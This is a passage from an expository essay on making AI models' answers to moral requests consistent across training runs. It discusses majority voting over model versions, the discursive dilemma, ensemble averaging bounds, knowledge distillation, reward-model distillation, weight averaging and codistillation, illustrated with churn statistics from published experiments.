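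If the versions also voted on whether majorities should decide moral questions, and most said no, a developer committed to following the majority would have to stop following it. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, finds the same incoherence in the view that people should always give ground when trusted advisers disagree with them. People can avoid it by giving ground on many matters but not on how to respond to disagreement. Similarly, a developer can leave the training rule out of the vote.

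### Consistency without a correct answer

Suppose that writing the message and declining are both acceptable. Two daughters with the same problem should still get the same help, which is a reason for consistency. But any single version already provides this consistency if the developer sets it to give its most likely answer, whereas the 70/30 model described earlier may not. So fairness between users supports having a fixed answer, but that answer could equally be the minority's or the majority's.

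Predictability over time is a better argument for consensus. Ganesh and colleagues note that conflicting predictions make it harder to plan. They also point out that advice on how to reverse a decision, such as what to change before reapplying for a loan, may no longer work if the lender has replaced its model in the meantime.

If each release is an independent draw from a population in which 70 percent of versions write the message, two successive releases have a 42 percent chance of differing, as calculated earlier. If the developer instead trains eleven new versions for each release and adopts their majority answer, the majority favors writing the message about 92 percent of the time, and the chance that successive releases differ falls to about 14 percent. A written rule on such requests could achieve the same stability, provided that training made the model follow it, and the developer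 could choose the rule for its merits.

### The same rejection everywhere

Uniformity has a drawback when many institutions rely on the same judgement. Jain and colleagues use the term outcome homogenisation for cases in which the same people repeatedly suffer errors or bad outcomes. Suppose six out of ten versions of a hiring model would reject a qualified applicant, and she applies to five employers. If each employer uses its own randomly drawn version, the probability that all five reject her is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. That probability rises to 60 percent if they all share one randomly drawn version, and to 100 percent if they all use a model trained to give the majority answer. The majority-trained model benefits an applicant whom only four of the ten versions would reject, because every employer accepts him.

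The consensus choice is also not necessarily better than the others. There are more than 3.2 million ways to fill ten jobs from 25 qualified applicants. A consensus model that ranks the 25 and takes the top ten rejects the same fifteen people wherever they apply. Jain and colleagues discuss a proposal to pick a model at random from the Rashomon set, which spreads the rejections among more people.

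Their case study of healthcare allocation suggests that varying the model only partly solves the problem. They sampled equally good models in several ways, and the resulting allocations still tended to exclude the same people. They partly attribute this to biases in the available data, which can lead all the good models to rate some qualified people as risky. Ensembles did not help either, since they poorly represented the full range of equally good allocations.

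Developers also resemble each other because they make the same conventional choices, as Ganesh and colleagues point out. Consensus training could increase this resemblance. If each developer included its rivals' open base models in its version population to broaden its consensus, the developers' targets would move closer together.

How much of this applies to moral advice depends on what else people can do. The daughter can write the message herself or ask a friend. Someone who wants to leave a violent partner and has no one else they can safely ask loses much more if every chatbot declines to help.

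### When majorities contradict each other

A model answers many connected questions. If it answers each one as most of its alternative versions would, its answers can contradict each other even when every version is consistent. Political theorists call this the discursive dilemma.

Suppose a user's flatmate has stopped eating, and the user has promised to keep this secret but asks the model whether to tell the flatmate's parents. Three versions of the model all hold that the user should tell them if and only if the danger is real and telling them would help.

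| | Is the danger real? | Would disclosure help? | Disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Version B | Yes | No | No |
| Version C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A model trained separately on each majority answer would tell the user that the danger is real, that telling the parents would help, and that she should keep the secret. No version gave that combination of answers, which breaks the rule that all three versions accept.

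Averaging does not remove the problem. The mean probabilities of a "yes" are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which are coherent because a third of the versions accept both premises. But a model that gives its most likely answer to each question contradicts itself just as the majority did. If it samples the three answers separately, they break the rule 13 times in 27, or about 48 percent. A model that takes its earlier answers into account could avoid this within one conversation, but might still contradict itself if the user asks the last question in a later conversation.

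The dilemma can also arise with more than three versions. Suppose that in a large population, a share *a* of the versions accepts each of two premises, and that accepting one is independent of accepting the other. Then a share *a*² accepts the conclusion. The majority therefore accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion whenever *a* is between 50 and about 71 percent. With three premises, the upper limit rises to about 79 percent. Moral questions often depend on several considerations, so the dilemma could be common where versions are closely divided.

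List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the difficulty is general. No voting procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual views, treat all voters equally, decide every proposition by the same rule, and always produce a complete and consistent set of answers. A developer who wants consistency has to give up one of the other conditions.

One reply is to let the versions vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from the majority views. In the example, the trained model would advise disclosure and could explain why. But this method can override every version. Suppose there are three premises and each of three versions rejects a different one. Each premise has a two-to-one majority, so the model advises disclosure, although all three versions advise against it. The developer would also have to decide what the premises are. If one version keeps the secret because a promise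 matters in itself, a vote on danger and usefulness omits that reason.

The other reply is to adopt all the answers of whichever version is closest to the rest. The result is as consistent as that version, and being closest to the others is a better reason for choosing it than the luck of the seed. But versions can tie. Versions A, B and C each differ from both of the others on exactly two of the three answers, so all three are equally central, and the developer would have to choose between them by chance or for some other reason.

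## How are many versions averaged and distilled into one model?

After choosing the population of versions, a developer combines their answers and trains one model to give the combined answer. Averaging is the oldest way to combine models, and one line of algebra shows why it helps.

### Why averaging helps

Suppose two models predict the same number and miss the true value by a and b. Their average misses it by (a + b)/2, and

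((a + b)/2)² = (a² + b²)/2 − (a − b)²/4.

The left side is the squared error of the average prediction. Since a − b is also the difference between the two predictions, the right side is the mean of the two models' squared errors minus a quarter of their squared disagreement. If the models predict 0.2 and 0.8 and the true value is 1, their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04, with a mean of 0.34. A quarter of their squared disagreement is 0.09. Subtracting gives 0.25, the squared error of the average prediction of 0.5.

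So unless the two models agree, averaging their predictions gives a lower squared error than picking one model at random would on average. It can still be worse than picking the better model. The model that predicted 0.8 has a squared error of only 0.04, and a developer who knew this would use that model alone. Averaging is useful when developers can't tell which model is better, which is usually the case with alternative versions of a model.

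With more than two models, the squared error of the averaged prediction equals the models' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions around the mean. Averaging therefore removes the part of the error that differs between models and leaves the part they share.

### How much two averages can still differ

Even if averaging lowers the error, two developers who each average ten versions might not arrive at the same answer. Eaton and colleagues limit how far apart the two can be by turning the identity around. For any two models,

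squared disagreement = 2 × (error of one + error of the other − 2 × error of their average).

Two models can therefore disagree a lot only if averaging them would remove a lot of error.

Eaton and colleagues apply this to stacking, in which a learner trains k models and then uses linear regression to find the weighted combination with the lowest squared error. Suppose learners A and B each do this with their own k models, and imagine a learner C who has all 2k. The midpoint between A's and B's predictions is one of the combinations open to C, so C's error is no higher than the midpoint's. Putting C's error in place of the midpoint's therefore gives an upper limit on the disagreement between A and B. If Rₖ is the expected error with k models, then A and B each have expected error Rₖ, C has R₂ₖ, and the expected squared disagreement between A and B is at most

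4(Rₖ − R₂ₖ).

If doubling k lowers the error by 0.005, the limit on the disagreement is four times that, or 0.02, so the two predictions typically differ by no more than about 0.14. Eaton and colleagues advise developers to keep doubling k until the error on fresh data barely falls. They also construct cases in which the disagreement comes arbitrarily close to the limit, so no factor smaller than 4 would work in general.

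The result assumes that the models are independent draws from one distribution, that they predict numbers, and that each learner finds the best weights. It extends to any strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards at least as steeply as some parabola. The factor 4 then becomes 8/μ, where μ measures the curvature (for squared error μ is 2, which gives 4). The theorem does not apply directly to language models, because the usual loss for next-word prediction is not strongly convex. That loss depends only on the probability of the word that actually came next, so it stays the same however the model divides the remaining probability among the other words.

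A and B can also agree on a wrong answer. This happens when all the versions make the same mistake, and adding more of them doesn't reduce the error. The error can also stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly if the population contains a rare but very accurate model.

For true values between 0 and 1, the error has to level off as models are added, because it can't fall below zero. Eaton and colleagues show that for some k no larger than 2^(1/α), doubling the number of models from k to 2k reduces the error by at most α. For α = 0.005, that bound is 2²⁰⁰ models, so in practice a developer has to measure how the error changes with k.

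A similar limit applies to disagreement between single networks. A network of size 2n can contain two networks of size n and average their outputs. So if two networks are each close to the best possible for their size, their disagreement is at most about four times the reduction in error from doubling the size. Eaton and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why independently trained large language models agree as often as they do. If so, larger versions would agree more even without averaging, although nobody can check that training has found nearly the best network of a given size.

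### Averages without a correct answer

Unlike stacking, a plain average doesn't need correct answers to fit weights, and the question about the father's driving has no agreed answer. If the versions' predictions on a request have variance σ², the average of k independent versions has variance σ²/k, and two such averages have an expected squared difference of 2σ²/k. Eaton and colleagues' formula gives the same result for plain averages, but a developer can calculate 2σ²/k from the versions' answers alone.

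Suppose 70 percent of versions always write the daughter's message and 30 percent always refuse, so σ² is 0.21. Two averages, each over eleven versions, then typically differ by about 20 percentage points. If the developers take a majority vote instead, two votes can only match or differ. The table shows how often two independent votes would differ, in percent, for this request and for one on which the population is more evenly split.

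| Versions in each vote | 70/30 split | 55/45 split |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 50 |
| 3 | 34 | 49 |
| 11 | 14 | 46 |
| 31 | 2 | 41 |
| 101 | under 0.1 | 26 |

Eleven versions are enough to make the vote fairly stable when the population clearly leans one way. They hardly help on a close question, where even a hundred versions leave a one-in-four chance that repeating the whole procedure would reverse the answer.

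These figures also assume that each developer samples the whole population. In the earlier example with three pretraining runs, the variance was 0.099 within runs and 0.144 between them. If two developers each pretrain once and average k post-training seeds, the expected squared difference between their averages is 2 × (0.144 + 0.099/k). That is 0.49 for single versions and 0.31 for averages of ten. Adding more seeds cannot reduce it below 0.29.

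Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, measured how much small ensembles vary in practice. For each task, they fine-tuned many copies of a pretrained language model with different seeds and kept 100 whose error was within three percentage points of the best. From these they drew 500 random ensembles of each size (1, 3, 5, 10 and 30 models) and used each ensemble to decide which cases a human expert should review. An ensemble refers a case to the expert if its average prediction is close to 50 percent, or if small changes to the input shift its members' predictions.

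When the task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, single models failed to refer about 40 percent of their own wrong answers, ensembles of three about 25 percent, and the full set of 100 about 15 percent. Beyond about ten members, extra models made little difference. The ensembles probably look somewhat more stable than they are because they were all drawn from one pool, and two random ensembles of 30 from a pool of 100 share nine members on average. The mistakes that remained with all 100 models include those on which the models confidently agreed.

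### From many models to one

Running ten models for every request takes about ten times as much compute as running one. The largest open models have up to trillions of weights, as *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) points out, so a single copy can fill terabytes of memory. With distillation, the developer needs the ten models only during training and then runs only the student.

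The first of four steps is to train the versions. Researchers commonly use the same design and data with different seeds. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, considers this a safe way to build an ensemble but warns that models differing only in seed are a small, biased subset of the models a design can produce. A developer who thinks the learning rate or data mix was also chosen without a decisive reason would have to vary those too.

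Next, the developer collects the versions' outputs on a set of inputs. The inputs don't need to come with correct answers, so distillation can be used for moral questions. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* gives a theoretical guarantee for one such case. An ensemble of text generators produces reasoning for a set of new prompts by majority vote, and a single generator is trained on the resulting text. Given enough prompts, the single generator's error shrinks at the same rate as the ensemble's. The guarantee applies to problems with a correct chain of reasoning, and it requires the new prompts to come from the same source as those the generator will be given later. It therefore doesn't cover a model that is distilled on homework questions and then asked by a daughter about her father.

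The third step is to combine the outputs into a consensus target, and the fourth is to train the student on it. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write the standard loss, which dates from 2015, in this form:

loss = α · H(y, s) + (1 − α) · τ² · H(t_τ, s_τ).

H is the cross-entropy, the sum over all answers of −(target probability) × log(student's probability). The first term compares the student's probabilities, s, with the correct label, y. The second compares them with the ensemble's combined probabilities, t. α sets the balance between the two terms. For a question with no correct label, α has to be 0, or the student will learn partly from whatever label an annotator gave.

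The symbol τ is the temperature. A network produces a raw score for each answer, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Dividing the logits by a τ above 1 before the conversion flattens the probabilities. The factor τ² keeps the second term from shrinking as τ grows. At a temperature of 2, a 70/30 target becomes roughly 60/40. A student that matches 60/40 at that temperature gives 70/30 at a temperature of 1, so a perfect student would learn the same thing at either setting. The temperature does affect how strongly training pushes an imperfect student to match the less likely answers.

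*Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) uses a current recipe for small language models. Each student has 58 million weights and learns from two larger teachers trained on the same text. By default, one teacher has the Llama design and the other has the GPT-2 design. At each position in the text, the recipe averages the teachers' logits and applies a temperature of 2. The student's loss gives equal weight to its mismatch with this average and its mismatch with the word that came next.

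### Three ways to combine the answers

Stanton and colleagues average the teachers' probabilities. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) average logits instead, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities described in the first section. With ten versions, these two rules and the majority vote can give quite different targets for the probability of writing the message.

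| The ten versions | Mean of probabilities | Mean of logits | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven write it with probability 0.99, three with 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 1 |
| Six write it with probability 0.55, four with 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Nine write it with probability 0.7, one with 0.00001 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 1 |

In the last row, one version that is almost certain to refuse outweighs nine that mildly favour writing the message, but only if the developer averages logits. That might be desirable if extreme confidence indicated a good reason, but for a moral question there is usually no way to check whether it does. Averaging logits therefore risks giving the most weight to whichever version training happened to make most extreme.

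A student trained on averaged probabilities learns a soft target, which spreads probability over several answers. If it learns the 70/30 mean perfectly and the developer samples at a temperature of 1, which leaves the student's probabilities unchanged, it refuses three times in ten. Chance then acts at each reply instead of once in training. At a temperature of 0.5, the student would still refuse about 16 percent of the time.

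The developer can remove this chance by using greedy decoding, in which the model always gives its most likely answer, or by training on a hard target, which assigns all the probability to the winner of a vote. Hard targets are unstable on close questions. At a 55/45 split, two averages of eleven versions typically differ by 21 percentage points, while two votes of eleven versions give opposite answers 46 percent of the time. Greedy decoding from the average has the same weakness, because it also turns a small lead into a certainty.

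The mean and the vote discard information about how the versions disagree. A mean of 0.7 could come from ten versions that are each 70 percent likely to write the message, or from seven that are certain to write it and three that are certain to refuse. *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) describes methods that preserve this information. One trains a separate small student for each teacher. Another, distribution distillation, treats the teachers' probabilities on an input as random draws from a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over sets of probabilities) and trains the student to predict that distribution's parameters. With two answers, parameters of 70 and 30 describe versions that are nearly all about 70 percent likely to write the message, while parameters of 0.07 and 0.03 describe versions that are nearly all certain but split seven to three.

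### When the answer is a long reply

A classifier chooses from a fixed list, but a chatbot writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers can combine the versions' outputs at each token or combine their whole replies, and the two methods give different results.

Combining the versions' predictions at each token directly extends the classifier method, and *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* and Kim and colleagues both do it. This requires all the versions to divide text into the same tokens. Versions that differ only in seed do, but a version built on Llama and one built on Gemma don't, so a population with several base models would need another method or some way to translate between vocabularies.

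Averaging at each token can also produce replies that hardly any version would write. Suppose seven of ten versions would write the message and three would refuse, and sampling from the average produces the opening of a refusal. All ten versions still count equally in choosing the next tokens, including the seven that would not have refused. If those seven would now offer the message 40 percent of the time, the average offers it 28 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.4). About 8 percent of all replies (0.3 × 0.28) would then start by declining to help with a lie and end by helping with it. The usual correction is to give more weight to the versions that assigned a higher probability to the preceding text, so that the three that refuse mostly determine how the refusal continues.

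Greedy decoding is less reliable here than with a fixed list, because it can pick a minority answer whose wording is more uniform. Suppose the seven versions open their replies in four different ways, each with an average probability of 17.5 percent, while the three refusals all open with "I". The most likely first token is then "I", at 30 percent, and the student writes a refusal.

Voting on whole replies avoids both problems. Each version answers each prompt in full, a person or another model groups the replies by decision, and the student trains only on replies from the largest group, so it learns one decision in several wordings. The grouping can introduce errors, since even human annotators often disagree about which verdict a piece of advice gives, as the Reddit experiment showed.

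A developer who prefers a soft target can train the student on complete replies, each written by a randomly chosen version. The student then learns the average over whole replies, so it has no reason to learn replies that mix versions, and the versions don't have to share a vocabulary. Kim and colleagues found that text sampled from individual ensemble members made better students than text sampled from the averaged ensemble. They judged students by how well they predicted ordinary text, so we can only infer that the same holds for the consistency of moral advice.

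### How faithfully students copy

All of this assumes that the student learns its target. Stanton and colleagues called the match between student and teacher fidelity, and measured it mainly as the share of inputs on which both give the same top answer. Fidelity exceeded 99 percent for a small network that recognises handwritten digits, but stayed far lower for a larger network that sorts photographs into 100 classes, even when student and teacher had the same design, so that a perfect copy was possible. Using a bigger student changed fidelity very little.

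The students failed to match their teachers mainly because training did not find the matching solution. They disagreed with their teachers even on the inputs used for distillation. Students distilled on the teachers' own training data were more accurate but less faithful than students distilled on data the teachers had not seen. Larger ensembles were easier to copy, although the gap in accuracy between ensemble and student widened as the ensemble grew.

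*Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) again found that students never fully agreed with their teachers, in experiments where both had the same design. On small datasets, the students that agreed more with their teachers also gained more accuracy. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that language models resembled their teachers more after distillation than after ordinary fine-tuning, but that a student's agreement with its teacher did little to predict how well it performed. A student can therefore score well without having learned the ensemble's consensus, so a developer must compare its answers with the ensemble's directly to find out whether it has.

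That comparison needs a baseline, because even two unrelated models with accuracies of 75 and 95 percent must agree on at least 70 percent of cases, where both are right. Stanton and colleagues therefore also compared each teacher with a student distilled from a different teacher. In a test like this, a student that has learned the consensus of the whole population should ideally match a new ensemble from that population as well as it matches the ensemble it was distilled from.

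### Do two students agree with each other?

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues ran a similar test on image classifiers in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021). They trained two models, distilled them into one student, repeated the whole process from scratch ten times, and measured churn between the resulting students. The table compares this churn with that between ordinarily trained models, as a percentage of test images.

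| Dataset | Ordinary models | Distilled students |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 26.8 | 18.9 |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 15.2 | 12.9 |
| iNaturalist (plant and animal species) | 27.0 | 25.3 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 14.3 | 9.8 |

Distillation reduced churn on every dataset, by 6 to 31 percent. For a rough comparison, averaging two independent models shrinks the typical gap between predictions by 29 percent, because the gap falls with the square root of the number of models. The students on CIFAR-100 and SVHN roughly matched that reduction, and the others achieved less.

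Some churn remains because the student's training depends on a seed. If each of two students disagrees with its ensemble on 10 percent of requests, and the two ensembles disagree on 5 percent, the students can disagree on up to 25 percent. Averaging more versions can reduce the disagreement between the ensembles, but it may not reduce the disagreement between each student and its ensemble. Reusing the same seed for every student would not remove all the churn. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained classifiers on graphics processors with identical starting weights and data order, and the models still disagreed on 3.7 percent of images. This happened because such hardware does not perform its arithmetic in exactly the same way each time.

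The more recent *Hierarchical Token Merging with Recursive Autoencoders for Unsupervised Grammar Induction* (2026) used much larger ensembles. It trained models to work out sentence structure without showing them a correct analysis. Their scores ranged from 0.01 to 1.00, depending almost entirely on luck. The experiment formed seven separate pools of 24 models, combined the analyses within each pool, and distilled them into students. In four of the pools, the models differed only in their seed. The students scored between 0.839 and 0.994, so the procedure removed most of the variation.

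As in the moral case, nobody could have picked the best of the 24 models during training, because that would have required the correct analyses. Combining the models still produced a nearly optimal one. However, correct analyses existed and some models in the pools had found them, and nobody can assume either about a moral question.

Among experiments on language models that differ only in seed, the one by Kim and colleagues is closest to the proposal. They trained eight models with 300 million weights each, varying the starting weights and the data order, and distilled the ensemble into one model the size of a single member. The student kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model at predicting text. They did not report whether two such students would agree. None of the experiments in this section tested students on value-laden requests.

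### Distilling reward models

A developer can also form a consensus earlier, among the reward models used in training. This avoids the problem of different vocabularies, because a reward model scores a whole reply with a single number.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, showed how to train a chatbot to reproduce a reward model's judgements directly. Write π(y) for the probability that the chatbot in training gives to reply y, and π₀(y) for the probability it gave before this training began. Its implicit reward for the reply is β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)), where β is a constant that controls how far the chatbot may move. A reply that has become more likely has a positive implicit reward. For two replies y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, the loss is

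(gap between the reward model's scores for y₁ and y₂ − gap between their implicit rewards)².

Minimising this loss over enough pairs gives the same chatbot as reinforcement learning with that reward model and a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The pairs don't need human labels.

The obvious way to combine several reward models is to add up their losses. Because each loss is a squared difference, the chatbot that minimizes the total matches the average of the reward models' score gaps. Its probabilities are the rescaled geometric mean of the probabilities from the chatbots that each reward model would produce alone. As with averaging logits, one reward model with very widely spread scores can dominate, so a developer would have to put the scores on a common scale first.

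Fisch and colleagues instead sought the chatbot with the largest improvement over the starting model, as measured by whichever reward model rates that improvement lowest. They proved that, among the chatbots that a single reward model would have produced, the solution is the one closest to the starting model. In practice, for each batch of examples, their training follows the reward model that the chatbot already matches best, while a second term keeps the chatbot close to the starting model. The method is cautious, but it does not measure consensus, because it does not count how many reward models favour a reply.

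The researchers tested the method on summaries of online posts, using one reward model as a stand-in for people's true preferences. They selected several sets of training data, in which the share of comparisons won by the longer summary ranged from 20 to 80 percent, and trained five reward models on subsets with different biases towards length. When the data favoured short summaries, contrary to the stand-in's preference, the five-model method generally did best. When the data favoured long ones, distilling a single reward model did best. On a dataset about helpfulness with no added bias, another language model preferred the five-model chatbot's replies to the starting model's 65.8 percent of the time. The figure was 65.6 percent with one reward model and 64.2 percent with the standard method, which uses none.

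The benefit therefore came mainly from reward models with deliberately different biases. Fisch and colleagues also tried an ensemble of snapshots from a single reward model's training, and saw no gain. Reward models that differ only by seed would probably fall between the two. Averaging such models doesn't guarantee improvement either. In the GPT-2 experiment described earlier, the reward was the average of ten scoring layers, and 29 percent of the runs still ended below the starting model.

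### What it costs

Distilling k versions into a student of the same size takes k + 1 training runs. Bhojanapalli and colleagues estimate that distilling two models takes three times as much compute as training one. Ten versions require eleven runs, or twenty-two if the developer repeats the procedure to check that it gives the same answers. Having every version respond to the distillation prompts also takes compute, though usually much less than training does.

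Almost nobody could afford to pretrain a leading chatbot eleven times. Repeating only the fine-tuning is far cheaper, but it leaves out the variation between pretraining runs. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (2026) distilled several fine-tuned variants of Phi-2, a small Microsoft language model, by training a small set of weights added to the original. The distilled model was slightly more accurate than a uniform average and needed only one pass through the network per prediction. However, finding the best mix of variants and then distilling it took about twice as much optimisation as fusing the variants directly.

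Developers may come to train several base models for other reasons. Kim and colleagues note that the supply of web text grows by about 3 percent a year, while the computation spent on pretraining quadruples each year. They studied pretraining with scarce data and plentiful computation, using 200 million tokens of text. They estimate that a single model's prediction loss would not fall below 3.43, however large the model, while the loss of an ensemble of 300-million-weight models could fall to 3.27. An ensemble of three such models already did better than the limit for a single one. If this holds at the scale of current chatbots, developers will have a commercial reason to pretrain several versions, and the consensus target will require little computation beyond the distillation.

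## Can agreement be built in while a model trains?

Distilling ten versions takes eleven training runs, so researchers have looked for ways to make a model's answers stable with less training. Some methods build an ensemble from the variants a single run produces. Others train two models side by side and penalise disagreement between them, or train a new model to match the one it replaces. But a model can agree with its own earlier snapshots, its training partner or its predecessor and still differ from the versions that other seeds would have produced.

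### Ensembles from a single run

Self-ensembling began with image classifiers that had few labelled examples. In 2016 Samuli Laine and Timo Aila proposed temporal ensembling, in which the training program keeps a running average of the model's predictions for each example. If Z is the average so far and z is the newest prediction, the update is

Z ← α·Z + (1 − α)·z,

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old predictions fade. The loss includes a term that grows with the squared difference between the model's current prediction and Z. This term needs no correct label. Predictions for the same image vary during training because the weights change, dropout switches off different units, and the program alters the image slightly each time.

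The average for an example changes only when the model trains on that example again. This suits a small image dataset that the model goes through hundreds of times, but not a large language model, which is trained on most of its text only once or a few times.

A year later Antti Tarvainen and Harri Valpola got around this by averaging weights instead of predictions. Their method, the mean teacher, keeps two copies of the network. The student, with weights θ, learns in the usual way. The teacher's weights, θ′, follow the student's after every training step:

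θ′ ← α·θ′ + (1 − α)·θ.

The student's loss combines the usual term for the labels with a consistency loss,

average over inputs x of ‖f(x, θ, η) − f(x, θ′, η′)‖²,

where f gives the predicted probabilities, and η and η′ are separate draws of random noise, such as dropout masks. With α = 0.999, the teacher averages roughly the last thousand training steps. If the student switched from writing the daughter's message to refusing ten thousand steps ago, the earlier answer has practically no weight left in the teacher.

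### Averaging several fine-tuned models

Weight averaging can also combine separate fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained model. The combined model takes no more compute to run than any one of the originals. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the idea to 2018, when researchers averaged snapshots from a single run, and describes merging as a mainstream part of language model development today. Much of it combines models with different skills, such as coding and translation, rather than versions of the same model.

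WARM, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024, is closer to a consensus of versions. They fine-tuned several reward models on the same preference data, varying the data order and settings, and averaged their weights. On a summarisation task, a model trained with the averaged reward model beat one trained with a single reward model in 79 percent of comparisons. Google's 2025 report on its Gemma 3 models lists weight-averaged reward models among the sources of reward.

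When fine-tuning changes a network's weights only slightly, its logits change roughly in proportion, so a model with averaged weights has logits close to the average of the separate models' logits. For a chatbot, averaging logits corresponds to the geometric mean from the previous section.

The approximation fails when the models are far apart. By a bound that Song and Zheng give for two trained models, the loss of the averaged model exceeds the mean of their losses by at most

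(L/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²,

where L limits how sharply the loss can curve and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights. Copies fine-tuned from one base stay close together. Independently pretrained models do not, partly because the units in a layer can come in any order. Even ten units have more than 3.6 million orderings that compute the same function, and averaging two networks with different orderings mixes unrelated units. Researchers can reorder one network's units to match another's, but the matched networks may still need further correction before averaging works.

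Weight averaging works best on models that share their pretraining, and such models show little of the variation between pretraining runs. In the earlier invented example with three pretraining runs, averaging more fine-tuned models could remove only about 40 percent of the expected squared difference between two developers' answers. Snapshots of one fine-tuning run also share their post-training seed, so averaging them probably removes even less. This fits with Fisch and colleagues, who saw no gain from an ensemble of snapshots of one reward model.

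### Two models that pay for disagreeing

Two models with separate random starting weights can differ more than snapshots do. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers to minimise

L(w₁) + L(w₂) + β · average over inputs of [KL(p₁‖p₂) + KL(p₂‖p₁)].

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two models' weights, L is the ordinary loss on labelled examples, and p₁ and p₂ are the predicted probabilities. The sum in brackets is the symmetric KL divergence. After training, the developer keeps either model and discards the other.

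The weight β sets how much agreement between the models counts relative to fitting the labels. When β is zero, the models train independently. When it is very large, the labels hardly count, and two models that gave every answer equal probability would incur no penalty despite having learned nothing. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.08 and found the lowest churn between 0.01 and 0.06, depending on the dataset. On a moral question with no label, only the penalty remains, and it is the same whichever side the models agree on.

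The penalty depends on how far apart the models' probabilities are, not on whether the models give the same answer. The table applies the formula to two models' probabilities of writing the daughter's message.

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Same most likely answer? | Symmetric KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | No | 9.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.60 | Yes | 1.6 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | No | 0.68 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | No | 0.04 |

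With greedy decoding, a pair with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 gives opposite answers but receives about one fortieth of the penalty of a pair with 0.99 and 0.60, which gives the same answer. The penalty therefore mainly affects confident disagreements and has little effect on close questions, where a small change is enough to flip the answer.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues prove a related result about a model's lead, which is the gap in probability between its most likely answer and its next most likely one. Two models can give different answers only if the total difference between their probabilities is at least as large as the smaller of their leads. A developer can therefore reduce churn by bringing the models' probabilities closer together or by widening their leads.

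To widen the leads, the researchers added a term to the loss that rewards confident predictions. On ImageNet, this term alone lowered churn only from 15.2 to 14.9 percent. It also raised the average gap between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy from 3.7 to 6.2 percentage points. On a moral question, the same term could turn a 55 percent leaning into near certainty without any new reason for it.

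Training models to match each other is an older idea. Anil, Pereyra and colleagues called it codistillation in *Large Scale Distributed Neural Network Training Through Online Distillation* (2018) and used it mainly to spread training over more machines. The training loss penalizes each copy of a model for differing from the average prediction of the other copies. The copies can learn from old snapshots of each other, so the machines rarely have to exchange weights. On web text, two codistilled language models reached a given error after about 10,000 steps, while training an ensemble of two and then distilling it took 27,000.

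Another group independently developed a similar method, deep mutual learning, in 2017. Each network's loss includes the KL divergence between its partner's predictions and its own. The group reported that the method was more accurate than ordinary distillation, but Anil and colleagues traced at least one such gap to a teacher that had overfitted its training data. With a different snapshot of that teacher, ordinary distillation reached the same 70.7 percent accuracy.

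R-Drop, introduced in 2021 and used for language tasks such as translation, needs only one model. During training, it runs each input through the network twice with different dropout masks and adds the symmetric KL divergence between the two outputs to the loss. This penalty makes the model less sensitive to dropout, but both passes use the same weights, so it includes no outputs from models trained with other seeds.

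Researchers differ on when the penalty should start. Anil and colleagues left it out early in training, partly to keep the models different for longer. Bhojanapalli and colleagues reduced churn by raising it gradually from the beginning, before the models could drift far apart. Starting early may be worse for forming a consensus among versions, because the models may never develop the different answers that the consensus is supposed to weigh.

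### Would a separately trained model agree?

Agreement between two partner models does little to help the daughter if another pair, trained the same way, would have ended up giving the opposite answer. The better test is to repeat the whole procedure, keep one model from each pair, and compare them.

Anil and colleagues did this with 43 million records of whether people clicked on online adverts. When they trained a single network twice, its predicted click probabilities differed by 0.029 on average between the two runs. The difference was 0.022 for ensembles of two networks and 0.019 for codistilled networks, about a third less than for single networks.

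Bhojanapalli and colleagues ran the same kind of test ten times on each of the five image datasets described in the previous section. The table shows churn between separate runs, as a percentage of test images.

| Dataset | Ordinary models | Distilled from two models | Codistilled | Codistilled, with confidence term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.8 | 18.9 | 17.7 | 17.1 |
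| ImageNet | 15.2 | 12.9 | 11.5 | 11.1 |
| iNaturalist | 27.0 | 25.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 |
| SVHN | 14.3 | 9.8 | 8.5 | 7.8 |

Codistillation produced less churn than distilling an ensemble on all five datasets, and it took the compute of two training runs instead of three. The advantage was smallest on CIFAR-10, at about 0.2 percentage points. The researchers reported each method at the setting that gave the lowest churn, which favors the methods they tuned. Codistillation did not reduce accuracy, and on ImageNet codistilled models reached 76.7 percent, compared with 76.0 percent for ordinary models.

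So the penalty also increases agreement with models outside the pair. It cut churn by 20 to 41 percent compared with ordinary training. That is roughly the reduction expected from averaging two independent models, so each pair plausibly settles near the average of what its members would have learned alone.

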